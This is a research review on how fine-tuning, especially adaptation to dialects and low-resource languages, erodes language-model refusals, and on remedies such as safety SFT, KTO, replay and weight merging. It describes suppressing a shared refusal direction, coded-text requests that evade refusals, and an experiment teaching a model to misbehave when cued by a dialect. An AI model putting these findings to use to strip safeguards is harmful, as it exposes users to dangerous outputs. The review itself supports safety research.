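Suppose the base model starts to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.70 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.90. It then gives a harmful answer with probability 0.63. Shallow safety tuning lowers the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, so the product falls to 0.009. If later training on harmless dialect text raises the first probability to 0.30, the product rises to 0.27, although the model has learned nothing new about crime or weapons.

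Harmless training can weaken refusals because chat models also have fixed openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the answers in many datasets omit. If the chat model gave the first word of a training answer a probability of 0.1%, the loss on that word is ten times the loss on a later word with a probability of 50%. Training therefore makes large changes to how the model starts its replies, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these changes also affect how it starts refusals.

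Changes to the opening words may explain the weaker refusals, because the largest corrections to those words and most of the rise in Llama 2's violation rate both occurred early in training. On the message summaries, the violation rate was 22.1% after only ten training steps and 25.5% after more than 600. The corresponding rates for the database queries were 13.6% and 14.9%.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation less than it first appears to. The team penalized the model for departing from its original predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. After training on the summaries, the violation rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the penalty. But with the weak penalty on every token, the rate was 3.9%, so the stronger penalty on the opening tokens made almost no difference. It made a big difference only when the training data were harmful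 (4.6%, compared with 86.2% with the weak penalty throughout).

The runs with a penalty also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, when most of the damage normally happens. Qi and colleagues credit most of the overall improvement to the penalty rather than to this gradual increase. For harmless data, though, either alone may have been enough to prevent the damage, and the experiment doesn't show that the damage is in the first five tokens.

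If the explanation is right, dialect instructions are probably a risky kind of harmless data, because nearly every training answer opens with a word the original model would not have chosen. Atlas-Chat, for example, had to learn to begin in Darija even when the question was in English. Training that makes English or Standard Arabic openings less likely could also make refusals that start with them less likely, and if the data contain few refusals in Darija, the model has few examples from which to learn replacements. KrishokChat's behavior fits this explanation, since its training data always supplied an answer. The Basque models' smaller loss of safety also fits, since the opening words of answers that Llama had written itself needed little correction.

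Shallow alignment explains less about the effect of continued pretraining, because forum posts and novels don't contain questions followed by answers. "Elasticity" may explain it better. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions this in its survey of proposed causes, as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return quickly towards its pretrained behaviour because there is so much more pretraining data than fine-tuning data. If models do this, further training on raw dialect text could easily make them lose refusals, since it closely resembles the original pretraining. The survey also mentions evidence that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. The outcome would then depend on whether dialect training changes those weights, which a team can't tell from the text it collects.

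### Does similar data do more damage?

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* offers an explanation based on the data. A model learns to refuse from a particular set of examples, and later training should do more damage if it resembles that set. The team measured similarity through the numbers that a model computes internally at the last token of each example. For two such lists of numbers, a and b,

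similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as geometric vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The team built several versions of its chat model, each using the safety examples most similar to the planned training data, the least similar, or a random selection. It then fine-tuned them all on the same harmless data. The table gives the violation rates after fine-tuning, in percent.

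| Model | Safety examples | Later training data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 5,000 | Summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Summaries | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B | 5,000 | Summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
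| 13B | 1,000 | Summaries | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest rate in every row, so similarity probably matters. But the effect is modest and not very consistent. In three of the four Alpaca rows, random safety data did worse than the most similar data, which the explanation doesn't predict.

The largest gap between the most and least similar safety data, 10.3 points, is for the 13B model trained on summaries with 5,000 safety examples. Part of this gap may have existed before training on the summaries. Averaged over the study's four datasets, the 13B models with the most similar safety data began at 16.7% and those with the least similar at 10.3%. Chance differences between training runs, like those Fraser and colleagues measured, could also explain part of the gap.

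The number of safety examples mattered more. The 7B model trained with all 7,774 had a violation rate of 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 45.3% to 56.3% for the versions trained with 1,000.

Very uniform data may also be a problem, whatever they resemble. When the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples of a single type, the model's violation rate rose from 0% to 56.3%. A hundred openly harmful examples raised it to 75.0%. The proposed explanation is that the model overfits to one narrow pattern. This matters for dialect projects because they often turn labelled datasets into thousands of near-identical requests. Larger projects such as Atlas-Chat mix these with conversations and stories, which may reduce the risk.

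It's hard to predict from similarity how training in a dialect will affect refusals. Darija looks nothing like the mostly English examples from which models learn to refuse, but a model may internally represent a Darija question much like the same question in Standard Arabic or English. If so, a dialect close to a well-supported language could be riskier than a distant one, contrary to what the experiments on forgetting would suggest.

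A university team can't easily check this for its own starting model because companies rarely publish their safety data. For the same reason, the similarity experiments used rebuilt chat models instead of finished ones.

### A refusal signal that languages share

Neither the opening words nor data similarity explains why English training made Llama 2 less safe in Vietnamese. Research on the inside of chat models suggests a reason. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can average these over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and subtract:

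refusal direction = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless)

In a toy model with two activations, the average activations might be (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so only the first activation distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. In a real model, strengthening activity along the refusal direction makes refusals more common and suppressing it makes them rare, so this activity helps cause refusals.

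In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether languages share this pattern. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages. Before any intervention, three chat models failed to refuse 0.4% to 9.6% of 572 harmful prompts in English, 3.8% to 16.3% in Arabic, and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. When the researchers suppressed the pattern measured on English prompts, refusals largely disappeared in the other languages too. Suppressing the pattern measured in German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect.

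If one pattern supports refusals in every language, harmless training that disturbs it in English would also weaken refusals in Vietnamese. That would explain the Llama 2 results. But Wang and colleagues didn't train the models further, so they haven't shown that fine-tuning damages the shared pattern.

Ivanova (2026) found limits to this sharing in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, where she repeated the test on the 14B chat version of Qwen2.5 with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the proportion of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse before and after she strengthened the English refusal pattern. It also shows a separation score, which is near 1 if the model's activations clearly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and near 0 if the two groups overlap.

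| Language | Not refused (%) | Not refused, English pattern strengthened (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

Belarusian behaved much like English, but Bashkir and Tajik did not. Patterns measured on Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little effect on refusals, even in those two languages. The low separation scores may explain this. If the model hardly distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones in Bashkir, subtracting one average from the other leaves mostly noise. Ivanova also found signs that the Bashkir pattern appears in later layers than the one she used, so measuring it there might have worked better.

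She concludes that the degree of sharing depends on how well the model already refuses in a language. This seems right, and it corrects Wang and colleagues' 2025 claim more than it refutes it, since they limited the claim to languages in which models refuse reliably.

The few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik still depended on the English pattern. When Ivanova suppressed it, the share of Tajik prompts not refused rose from 92.0% to 99.1%. That looks like a small change, but the model was refusing only 8.0% of the prompts to begin with, so the share of its refusals that disappeared was

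(99.1 − 92.0) / (100 − 92.0) = 0.89

or 89%. The corresponding figure for Bashkir is 81%. Strengthening the English pattern also roughly halved the share of prompts not refused in both languages. The model seems to have a working means of refusing that Tajik and Bashkir requests rarely trigger. The test used only harmful prompts, however, so the stronger pattern might have made the model refuse harmless ones as well.

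These rates overstate how often the model gave harmful replies, because they count every reply that isn't a refusal, including nonsense. In Belarusian, about 24% of replies weren't refusals, but only 16% counted as successful attacks. The gap could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, which Qwen probably writes less well. Google's software translated the prompts, and Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers. The results all come from one model that nobody had adapted, so they are evidence about whether safety training transfers to these languages, not about whether adaptation erodes it.

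For dialects, the most interesting contrast is between Belarusian and Tajik. Both are close relatives of much larger languages, Russian and Persian, but Belarusian shares its alphabet with Russian, while Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Persian uses Arabic ones. Perhaps refusals carry over to a close relative only if a shared script lets the model recognise it. Darija in Arabic letters might then behave like Belarusian, which would agree with SalamahBench, and Darija in Latin letters might behave more like Tajik. This is speculative, since Ivanova didn't test Persian and SalamahBench didn't compare the two scripts.

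### When a model learns a new form of text but not its refusals

Adaptation can also make a model more harmful without removing any refusal. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial code that replaces the letters of English text according to fixed rules. The code preserves the text's meaning, but a model can't read it without some practice.

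They trained the 8B chat version of Llama 3 with LoRA on harmless requests in code. In two other versions, a tenth of the training data was refusals of harmful requests, in plain English for one version and in code for the other. The team tested each version on 100 harmful requests and on school mathematics. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Training | Harmful answers, plain English | Harmful answers, code | Correct mathematics, code |
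|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless requests in code | 1.7 | 40.3 | 64.3 |
| The same, with refusals in plain English | 1.7 | 38.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with refusals in code | 1.0 | 8.3 | 65.3 |

The original model gave no harmful answers in code because it couldn't read the code, just as Qwen's Hausa was too broken to be harmful. After training, it solved almost as many coded mathematics problems as plain ones, but it also answered 40.3% of the coded harmful requests. It still refused nearly all of the same requests in plain English, so its refusals had remained intact there but hadn't transferred to the code it had just learned to read.

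Training on more refusals in plain English barely helped, because the model already refused such requests. Training on refusals in code helped a great deal and did not reduce performance in mathematics. This is the best available evidence that erosion and non-transfer need different remedies.

In one run, the model trained only on harmless requests complied with 41% of harmful requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear replies to the other 49%.

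In another test, the model rewrote each request in plain English before answering. Harmful answers fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and from 49.3% to 20.7% in a Gemma model. The models had evidently kept their old refusal behavior, and seeing the request in a familiar form often triggered it. This agrees with what Ivanova found in Tajik and Bashkir.

The experiment also shows that refusals and general skills don't have to decline together, so a drop in benchmark scores doesn't mean that refusals have weakened. On plain English, the version trained on harmless code lost about 11 points on school mathematics and 15 on a science test, but its rate of harmful answers rose by less than two points. In the summary and database experiments, Llama 2 got better at the new tasks but much worse at refusing.

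A dialect is only partly like this code. Web text contains at least some Darija and a lot of writing in related varieties, whereas the code doesn't appear in ordinary text. Egyptian Arabic shares its alphabet and many of its words with Standard Arabic, so most refusals carry over before any training, and a jump from 0% to 40% is unlikely. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to codes that work letter by letter.

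In other respects a dialect may be harder than the code, which follows fixed rules. Darija has no fixed spelling and has expressions that no rule could derive from Standard Arabic. A harmful request in local slang is perhaps the closest match to the code, because the starting model may not understand it at all until dialect training teaches it the words. Darija written in Latin letters is another likely case. In either case, a team could find that its model still refuses perfectly in Standard Arabic but has started to answer harmful requests in the dialect.

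Llama 2, by contrast, lost refusals in every language tested, including plain English. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Training on ordinary English instructions may change how a model treats all requests, while training on coded ones mostly changes how it treats coded requests. The studies also used different generations of Llama. Dialect training probably falls between the two, so it could plausibly weaken refusals in every language or mainly in the dialect.

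### Does misbehaviour learned in one dialect appear in another?

There is one preliminary test of how learned behaviour spreads between two dialects, and it concerns bad behaviour rather than refusals. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The test, an informal experiment, examined whether a model trained this way on requests in standard American English also behaves badly when people write in African American English.

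The test used pairs of requests that differed only in dialect, one in standard English and the other in African American English. GPT-4o scored how well-behaved the model's replies were, with ten sampled for each request. The starting model, again the 14B chat version of Qwen2.5, did about equally well in both dialects. After training on bad medical advice in standard English, it behaved badly in both, but its average score on most requests was somewhat better in African American English, so the misbehaviour had spread to new subjects more easily than to a new dialect.

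In the last step, the experimenter deliberately trained a model to give bad answers to African American English and good answers to standard English. The model then gave worse answers to African American English across the test, including on unrelated subjects, though some of its replies to standard English were bad too. A model can therefore learn to treat the dialect of a request as a cue for how to behave. In principle, Darija training data with no refusals could accidentally teach a model to answer every request in Darija.

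The evidence for this is thin. The experiment used one model family and a small set of requests, and results for some of them went against the general pattern. GPT models rewrote the requests in African American English, so the wording may not be what speakers would use, and no check by a native speaker is reported. The scores measure general good behaviour, not refusals of harmful requests, and the training data were deliberately harmful. Qwen2.5 also handled both varieties well before the experiment, which is rarely true of a model being adapted to a low-resource dialect.

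## What keeps or restores safety behaviour in the dialect?

The best-supported remedy is to train the model on safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, so it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Researchers have tried this in Singlish, colloquial Indonesian and Swiss German, and harmful answers fell by more than four fifths in all three. Teams can also adjust an adapted model's weights after training. This takes fewer resources, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks in English, and it mainly restores refusals the model had before adaptation.

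### Safe answers in Singlish

Singlish is the everyday English of Singapore, with words and grammar from Chinese varieties, Malay and Tamil. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of making a chat model safer in Singlish. The starting model was SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, an 8B model that AI Singapore adapted from Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages. It had no explicit safety tuning and refused 9.3% of toxic Singlish prompts. Llama 3 refused 15.6%, so the regional adaptation may have weakened refusals slightly, but the results table doesn't specify whether the base or chat version of Llama 3 was tested.

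The team took posts from a Singaporean forum and Reddit and used 21 conversational templates to turn them into prompts a user might write. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic prompts, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. The team also used SEA-Lion's own replies as the bad answers to toxic prompts and the good answers to harmless ones. Each training run used LoRA at rank 128 and 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

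The three methods were SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad, which are easier to collect in a dialect. For an answer y to a prompt x, it first measures how much more probable the answer has become:

r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

As in DPO, π is the probability from the model in training and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy. If good and bad answers have equal weight, the losses are

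loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. At the start, r and z are both zero and each loss is 0.5. With β at 1, a good answer that has become 7.4 times as probable has an r of 2, and its loss falls to 0.12. If z has also risen to 1, the loss is 0.27, because part of the gain only reflects the general drift. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

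The team tested each version on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless Singlish prompts. The last column shows results on ToxiGen, a standard English test for toxic language about minority groups. All values are percentages.

| Training | Toxic replies | Refusals of toxic prompts | False refusals | Toxic replies, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
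| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| SFT, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 4.5 |

The rate of toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, although the abstract claims 99%. The 99% figure fits the drop in the share of toxic prompts that the model didn't refuse, which fell by 99.6%, from 90.7% to 0.4%.

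The real improvement may still be greater than 83%. If the final model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts and 8.7% of its replies were rated toxic, at least 8.3% of its replies must have been refusals rated toxic. LionGuard, the Singlish toxicity detector that rated the replies, may have flagged these refusals because they repeated the offensive words. KTO alone has the lowest toxicity rate in the table, but it also refused much less often, so its rate may be low partly because LionGuard had fewer refusals to misjudge.

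KTO's advantage over DPO came from the training data. The team used only toxic prompts for DPO, so a refusal was always the better answer, and the resulting model refused 69.4% of harmless prompts. When the team restricted KTO to toxic prompts too, false refusals rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, higher than with SFT and DPO. A team could probably avoid these false refusals with DPO by adding harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal.

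SFT alone produced most of the safety improvement and added one false refusal per 100 harmless prompts, so it is a sensible first step for a small team. The researchers also tried KTO-S, a variant of KTO that changes the sign of z in some cases to make training steadier. Its safety scores were similar, but when it was applied after SFT, the false refusal rate was 4.1% instead of 1.0%. Scores on general benchmarks fell by about 3% on average after SFT, with or without KTO.

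This is some of the strongest evidence from a local variety, but it has limits. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the model had seen very similar ones. The prompts also concern toxic language, and a model that declines to repeat an insult about a minority may still explain how to commit fraud. Finally, the team added refusals to a model that had few, which isn't quite the same as preserving refusals during dialect training.

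### Formal Indonesian and its neighbours

A team may not need refusals written in the dialect if refusals in the standard variety carry over. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Indonesia. The team collected 2,514 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian. Some were translated from English and edited, and others were written about local subjects such as religion, separatism and traditional practices. They set aside 500 for testing and made versions of those 500 in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, which native speakers corrected. GPT-4o wrote safe answers to the remaining 2,014.

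The team then used LoRA to tune Sailor2 8B, a Southeast Asian chat model, on these 2,014 formal Indonesian examples in one pass. They chose Sailor2 because it was the least safe of ten models they had tested. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the 500 test prompts, leaving out Minangkabau, which Sailor2 doesn't support.

| Variety | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
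| Formal Indonesian | 40.2 | 7.0 | 83 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8 | 5.8 | 82 |
| Javanese | 39.2 | 9.0 | 77 |
| Sundanese | 35.6 | 9.0 | 75 |

Safety improved as much in colloquial Indonesian, the informal variety of the national language, as in formal Indonesian, and nearly as much in Javanese and Sundanese, which are separate languages. Across all four, unsafe answers fell proportionally most for requests for private or sensitive information (from 126 to 5) and for help with malicious acts (from 142 to 7). For misinformation, they fell only from 126 to 61, probably because a safe answer there requires knowing what is false, and a general habit of refusing doesn't provide that knowledge.

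Standard-variety refusal examples may work well when a model lacks refusals in every variety, but poorly when it already refuses in the standard variety and fails to do so in the dialect. This could explain why the Sailor2 result differs from the letter-code experiment of Li and colleagues, in which extra refusal examples in plain English barely helped with requests in code. Their model already refused nearly everything in plain English, whereas Sailor2 was unsafe in formal Indonesian to begin with and could already read the other varieties.

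Whether the tuning causes more false refusals is unknown, because the benchmark has no harmless prompts. The tuned model lost at most 0.9 points on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these don't measure whether it refuses innocent questions about religion. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and also judged the answers, and it may favour replies in its own style.

The same benchmark tested SahabatAI, an Indonesian model that a group outside Google built by further pretraining Google's Gemma 2 9B. It gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of formal prompts, 19.8% of colloquial prompts and 34.8% of Sundanese prompts. Google's own chat version gave unsafe answers to only 4.4% of the formal prompts and 4.8% of the colloquial ones. The gap could come from lost refusals or from weaker safety data at the instruction stage, and the two can't be told apart from the published scores. Either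 way, a team with 2,000 safety examples in the standard variety could try to narrow the gap at little expense.

### Generating multilingual safety data from templates

Most dialects have no equivalent of those 2,014 examples. Translating English ones is difficult because models often refuse to translate harmful text or soften it. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way around this, which removes the harmful words before translation:

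1. A generator model, Gemma 4 31B, finds the words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled slots.
2. A second model checks that the resulting template makes sense and that the slots are in the right places.
3. The generator translates the template, which is now harmless, and writes two paraphrases.
4. It fills the slots in the target language with harmful items, harmless items or, where they fit, local names and groups. Another check follows.

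For example, "How do I get a pistol through airport security?" would become a question about getting an [item] through security. Filling the slot with "insulin" gives a harmless question with almost the same wording. A model trained on both versions has to use the item to decide whether to refuse, because the rest of the sentence doesn't distinguish them.

The team expanded 2,500 English prompts into 44 languages and used 2,000 of the prompts for training. They made a separate test from 200 other prompts in 60 languages. Most of the leading models failed less often on the local versions than on the translated ones, but the local versions exposed different weaknesses. When the team held the wording fixed, fewer than half of the failing requests were the same for local and generic items. A team working on a dialect should therefore include some local names and slang, even if they don't make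 the prompts harder on average.

The team first used SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts, and ordinary instruction data, with the instruction data supplying 73.5% of the training signal. They then used DPO on the model's own answers. When a model hadn't refused a harmless prompt by itself, the team instructed it to refuse and used that refusal as the rejected answer. This gave them preference pairs for harmless prompts, which the Singlish project lacked. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, these made up 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs.

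Swiss German, one of the 44 training languages, is a group of dialects that people speak every day and write mainly in informal messages. The table compares it with standard German on the HarmBench-based test, for three chat models before and after both stages. The violation rates are for translated prompts, and all values are percentages.

| Model | Violations, Swiss German | Violations, German | False refusals, Swiss German | False refusals, German |
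|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8.9 → 0.9 | 7.4 → 0.7 | 8.6 → 6.7 | 13.8 → 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1 → 1.0 | 10.6 → 1.0 | 5.4 → 7.2 | 5.2 → 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13.0 → 1.0 | 13.2 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 21.1 | 5.3 → 14.6 |

Before training, the models were about as safe in Swiss German as in German, much as SalamahBench found for Arabic. Training brought violations down to about 1% in both. But after training, all three models wrongly refused questions more often in Swiss German than in German, and Llama did so nearly three times as often.

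Some of those refusals may not be mistakes. In a small human check covering 11 languages, raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened prompt still sounded harmful. These disputed labels affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between German and Swiss German, since the prompts in both come from the same templates.

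The models had seen Swiss German refusals in training, so these results don't tell us what happens in an unseen dialect. For that, the 16 test languages left out of training are more informative:

| Model | Violations, training languages | Violations, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

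Most of the benefit carried over to languages that were not in the training data. Bosnian is probably the best stand-in for an unseen dialect, because it is very close to Croatian and Serbian, which were both in the training data. Llama's violation rate in Bosnian fell from 20.1% to 1.7%, the same final rate as in Croatian and Serbian. More distant languages improved less. In Zulu, Apertus's violation rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. False refusals could also rise sharply in held-out languages. In Welsh, Llama's false refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 13.3%.

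Safety got much worse in one language the team did train on, Amharic, where Olmo's violation rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The starting model may have written Amharic too badly to give harmful answers, and training may have made it more coherent before it learned to refuse. The published rates can't confirm this, but they are a reason to look at each language separately.

The remedy also reduces general ability. After both stages, Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 68.5 and Apertus's from 63.3 to 51.4. The team suspects that the quality of its ordinary instruction data caused part of the loss. But a version of Apertus trained from the base model on safety data alone was worse at following instructions, scoring 39.2 compared with 66.9 when the mixture included ordinary instructions, and it made more false refusals.

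With enough safety data, inheriting the developer's refusals made little difference to Apertus, which is encouraging for teams that rebuild chat behaviour from a base model, as Nile-Chat did. After the same training, the Apertus base model had a violation rate of 1.5% and a false refusal rate of 7.7%, compared with 1.4% and 6.3% for the chat version. However, the training mixture had about 2.3 million examples, which few dialect projects can match.

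The method needs no native speakers to write prompts, but it needs a generator that writes the dialect well. A team working on Darija would have to check that its templates haven't drifted into Standard Arabic. All three models were general chat models that had not been trained on a large dialect corpus beforehand, and the experiment doesn't measure whether the new refusals would survive such training later.

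### Strengthening pathways that languages share

If languages share some of the neurons (single entries in a layer's activations) that produce refusals, it may be possible to train only those. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for such shared neurons in the feed-forward layers of three chat models. For English and nine other languages, including Bengali and Swahili, they compared 802 harmful requests that end in refusals with 1,000 ordinary conversations. They first selected the neurons that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers.

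They then joined these neurons into pathways. A link between two neurons in neighbouring layers counted if they tended to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if setting the first neuron to its ordinary level changed the second more than doing the same to a random neuron would. A shared pathway consists of links found in both English and the other language.

To test whether these pathways matter, the team replaced the pathways' activity with its average on ordinary conversations. Qwen3 8B's violation rate on a translated set of harmful requests rose from 32.5% to 91.7% outside English. Disrupting the same number of randomly chosen links left the rate at 32.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the pathways' activity raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%.

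The shared links clearly affect refusals, but a simple bridge between languages doesn't explain one result. In Qwen, disrupting all of a language's safety pathways raised the rate to 82.7%, less than disrupting only the part shared with English did. If every link only supported refusals, disrupting more of them should do at least as much damage. Some of the links not shared with English may work against refusals, or the disruption may change the model in less specific ways.

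Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights along these pathways, under 1% of the total, with English as the anchor language. On MultiJail, another set of translated harmful prompts, this lowered Gemma 2 9B's average violation rate across five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%. Ordinary SFT lowered it only to 11.2%, and a method that trains single safety neurons lowered it to 3.3%. In Bengali, their training lowered the rate from 20.3% to 4.1%, while DPO raised it to 23.8%.

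This method could suit dialects well because it targets the problem Ivanova found in Tajik and Bashkir, where the model could refuse but rarely did. However, the ten languages tested are all separate languages, not dialects. The main measure is the violation rate, which would be just as low if the model had started refusing more of everything, including harmless requests. Finding a dialect's pathways also requires examples of harmful requests and refusals in that dialect.

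### Replaying safety examples and restraining the updates

The remedies so far add a separate round of safety training. A team can also protect refusals while it trains the model on the dialect. Researchers in continual learning study how to train a model on new material without losing what it learned before, and one of their standard methods is replay. For refusals, this means mixing safety examples into the dialect data.

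In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared this approach, under the name SafeInstruct, with other defences. They trained chat models with LoRA on school mathematics or medical questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics training raised the violation rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 11.3% to 28.3%. With safety examples in the training data, the rate was 12.5%, and the mathematics score fell by less than a point. But safety examples barely helped when Llama 2 was trained on medical questions. Its violation rate rose from 5.0% to 12.5% without them and to 12.2% with them.

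Safety training doesn't seem to need many examples. Earlier work that Azmi and colleagues followed found that a few hundred can make a model substantially safer. For a dialect project, the language of the examples probably matters more than the number. English examples might protect English refusals, but Li and colleagues' result suggests that they would do little for requests that only the newly trained model can understand. For those requests, the training data needs refusals in the dialect. It also needs harmless dialect prompts on similar subjects, since the Hausa model refused many more harmless questions after SFT on safety examples.

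The other common approach is to limit how much the weights change. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried weight decay, which pulls the trained weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With LoRA, pulling the trained weights towards zero also pulls the model towards its starting point, so weight decay might protect refusals.

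Weight decay and dropout did not reliably preserve refusals. After medical training, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 38.9% of the HEx-PHI prompts with neither method, 32.2% with weight decay and 31.4% with dropout. After training on reasoning problems, the rate was 12.4% with neither, 30.7% with weight decay and 36.0% with dropout. Each method's strength was chosen by its score on the task, so a different setting might have protected refusals better. The penalty that Qi and colleagues used, which acts on the model's predictions instead of its weights, may be more promising.

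### Merging the adapted model with its starting model

Farn and colleagues' own remedy is simpler. They train the chat model as usual and then take a weighted average of the weights before and after. This is the straight-line version of ElChat's merging step, applied to every layer with the same λ:

θ(merged) = (1 − λ) θ(chat) + λ θ(tuned)

With LoRA, this means multiplying the added term BA by λ, so a team can try ten values in an afternoon without retraining. Ahmed scaled down his Hassaniya update in a similar way.

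The hope is that making the update smaller reduces the damage to refusals more than it weakens the new skill. The table gives violation rates on HEx-PHI, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and task | Before | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
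| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |

Merging reduced the harm in every row and barely affected the new skills, even improving them in several cases. Llama's reasoning score, for example, rose from 67.8% to 69.2%. But the violation rate never returned to its original level, and in Llama it stayed at least three times as high.

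The value of λ matters. For the Llama medical model, the team also tried two more elaborate ways of merging, which left violation rates of 23.4% and 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for a plain average. The team chose λ by task score without considering refusals, so it may have kept more of the update in those two cases, and the elaborate methods aren't necessarily worse. A dialect team should measure both violations and dialect skill at several values of λ and use both to choose.

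Farn and colleagues say they didn't explore multilingual tasks, and they report no false refusal rates. Merging shouldn't raise false refusals much above those of the starting model, because it moves the weights back towards that model. Merging needs no safety data, and no dialect data beyond what the team has already used.

Merging the adapted model with the original chat model may weaken the adaptation more for a dialect than for medicine or programming. A model that writes Darija has to overcome a strong tendency to write Standard Arabic, and shrinking the update could bring that tendency back. More importantly, merging can't supply refusals that the original model never had. If that model answered harmful requests in Latin-script Darija whenever it understood them, merging will help only by making the adapted model understand less.

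### SafeMERGE: choosing layer by layer

Averaging treats every layer alike, although dialect training may have disturbed refusals in only some of them. Djuhera and colleagues designed SafeMERGE to correct only those layers. It uses the developer's base and chat models, the team's tuned LoRA module, and a second LoRA module trained only on safety examples.

For each layer, the method first subtracts the base weights from the chat weights. The result, V, stands for what the developer's chat and safety training changed. It then projects the tuned update ΔW onto the directions in V and measures how far the projection points the same way as the original update:

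C = VVᵀ / |V|

ρ = cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW

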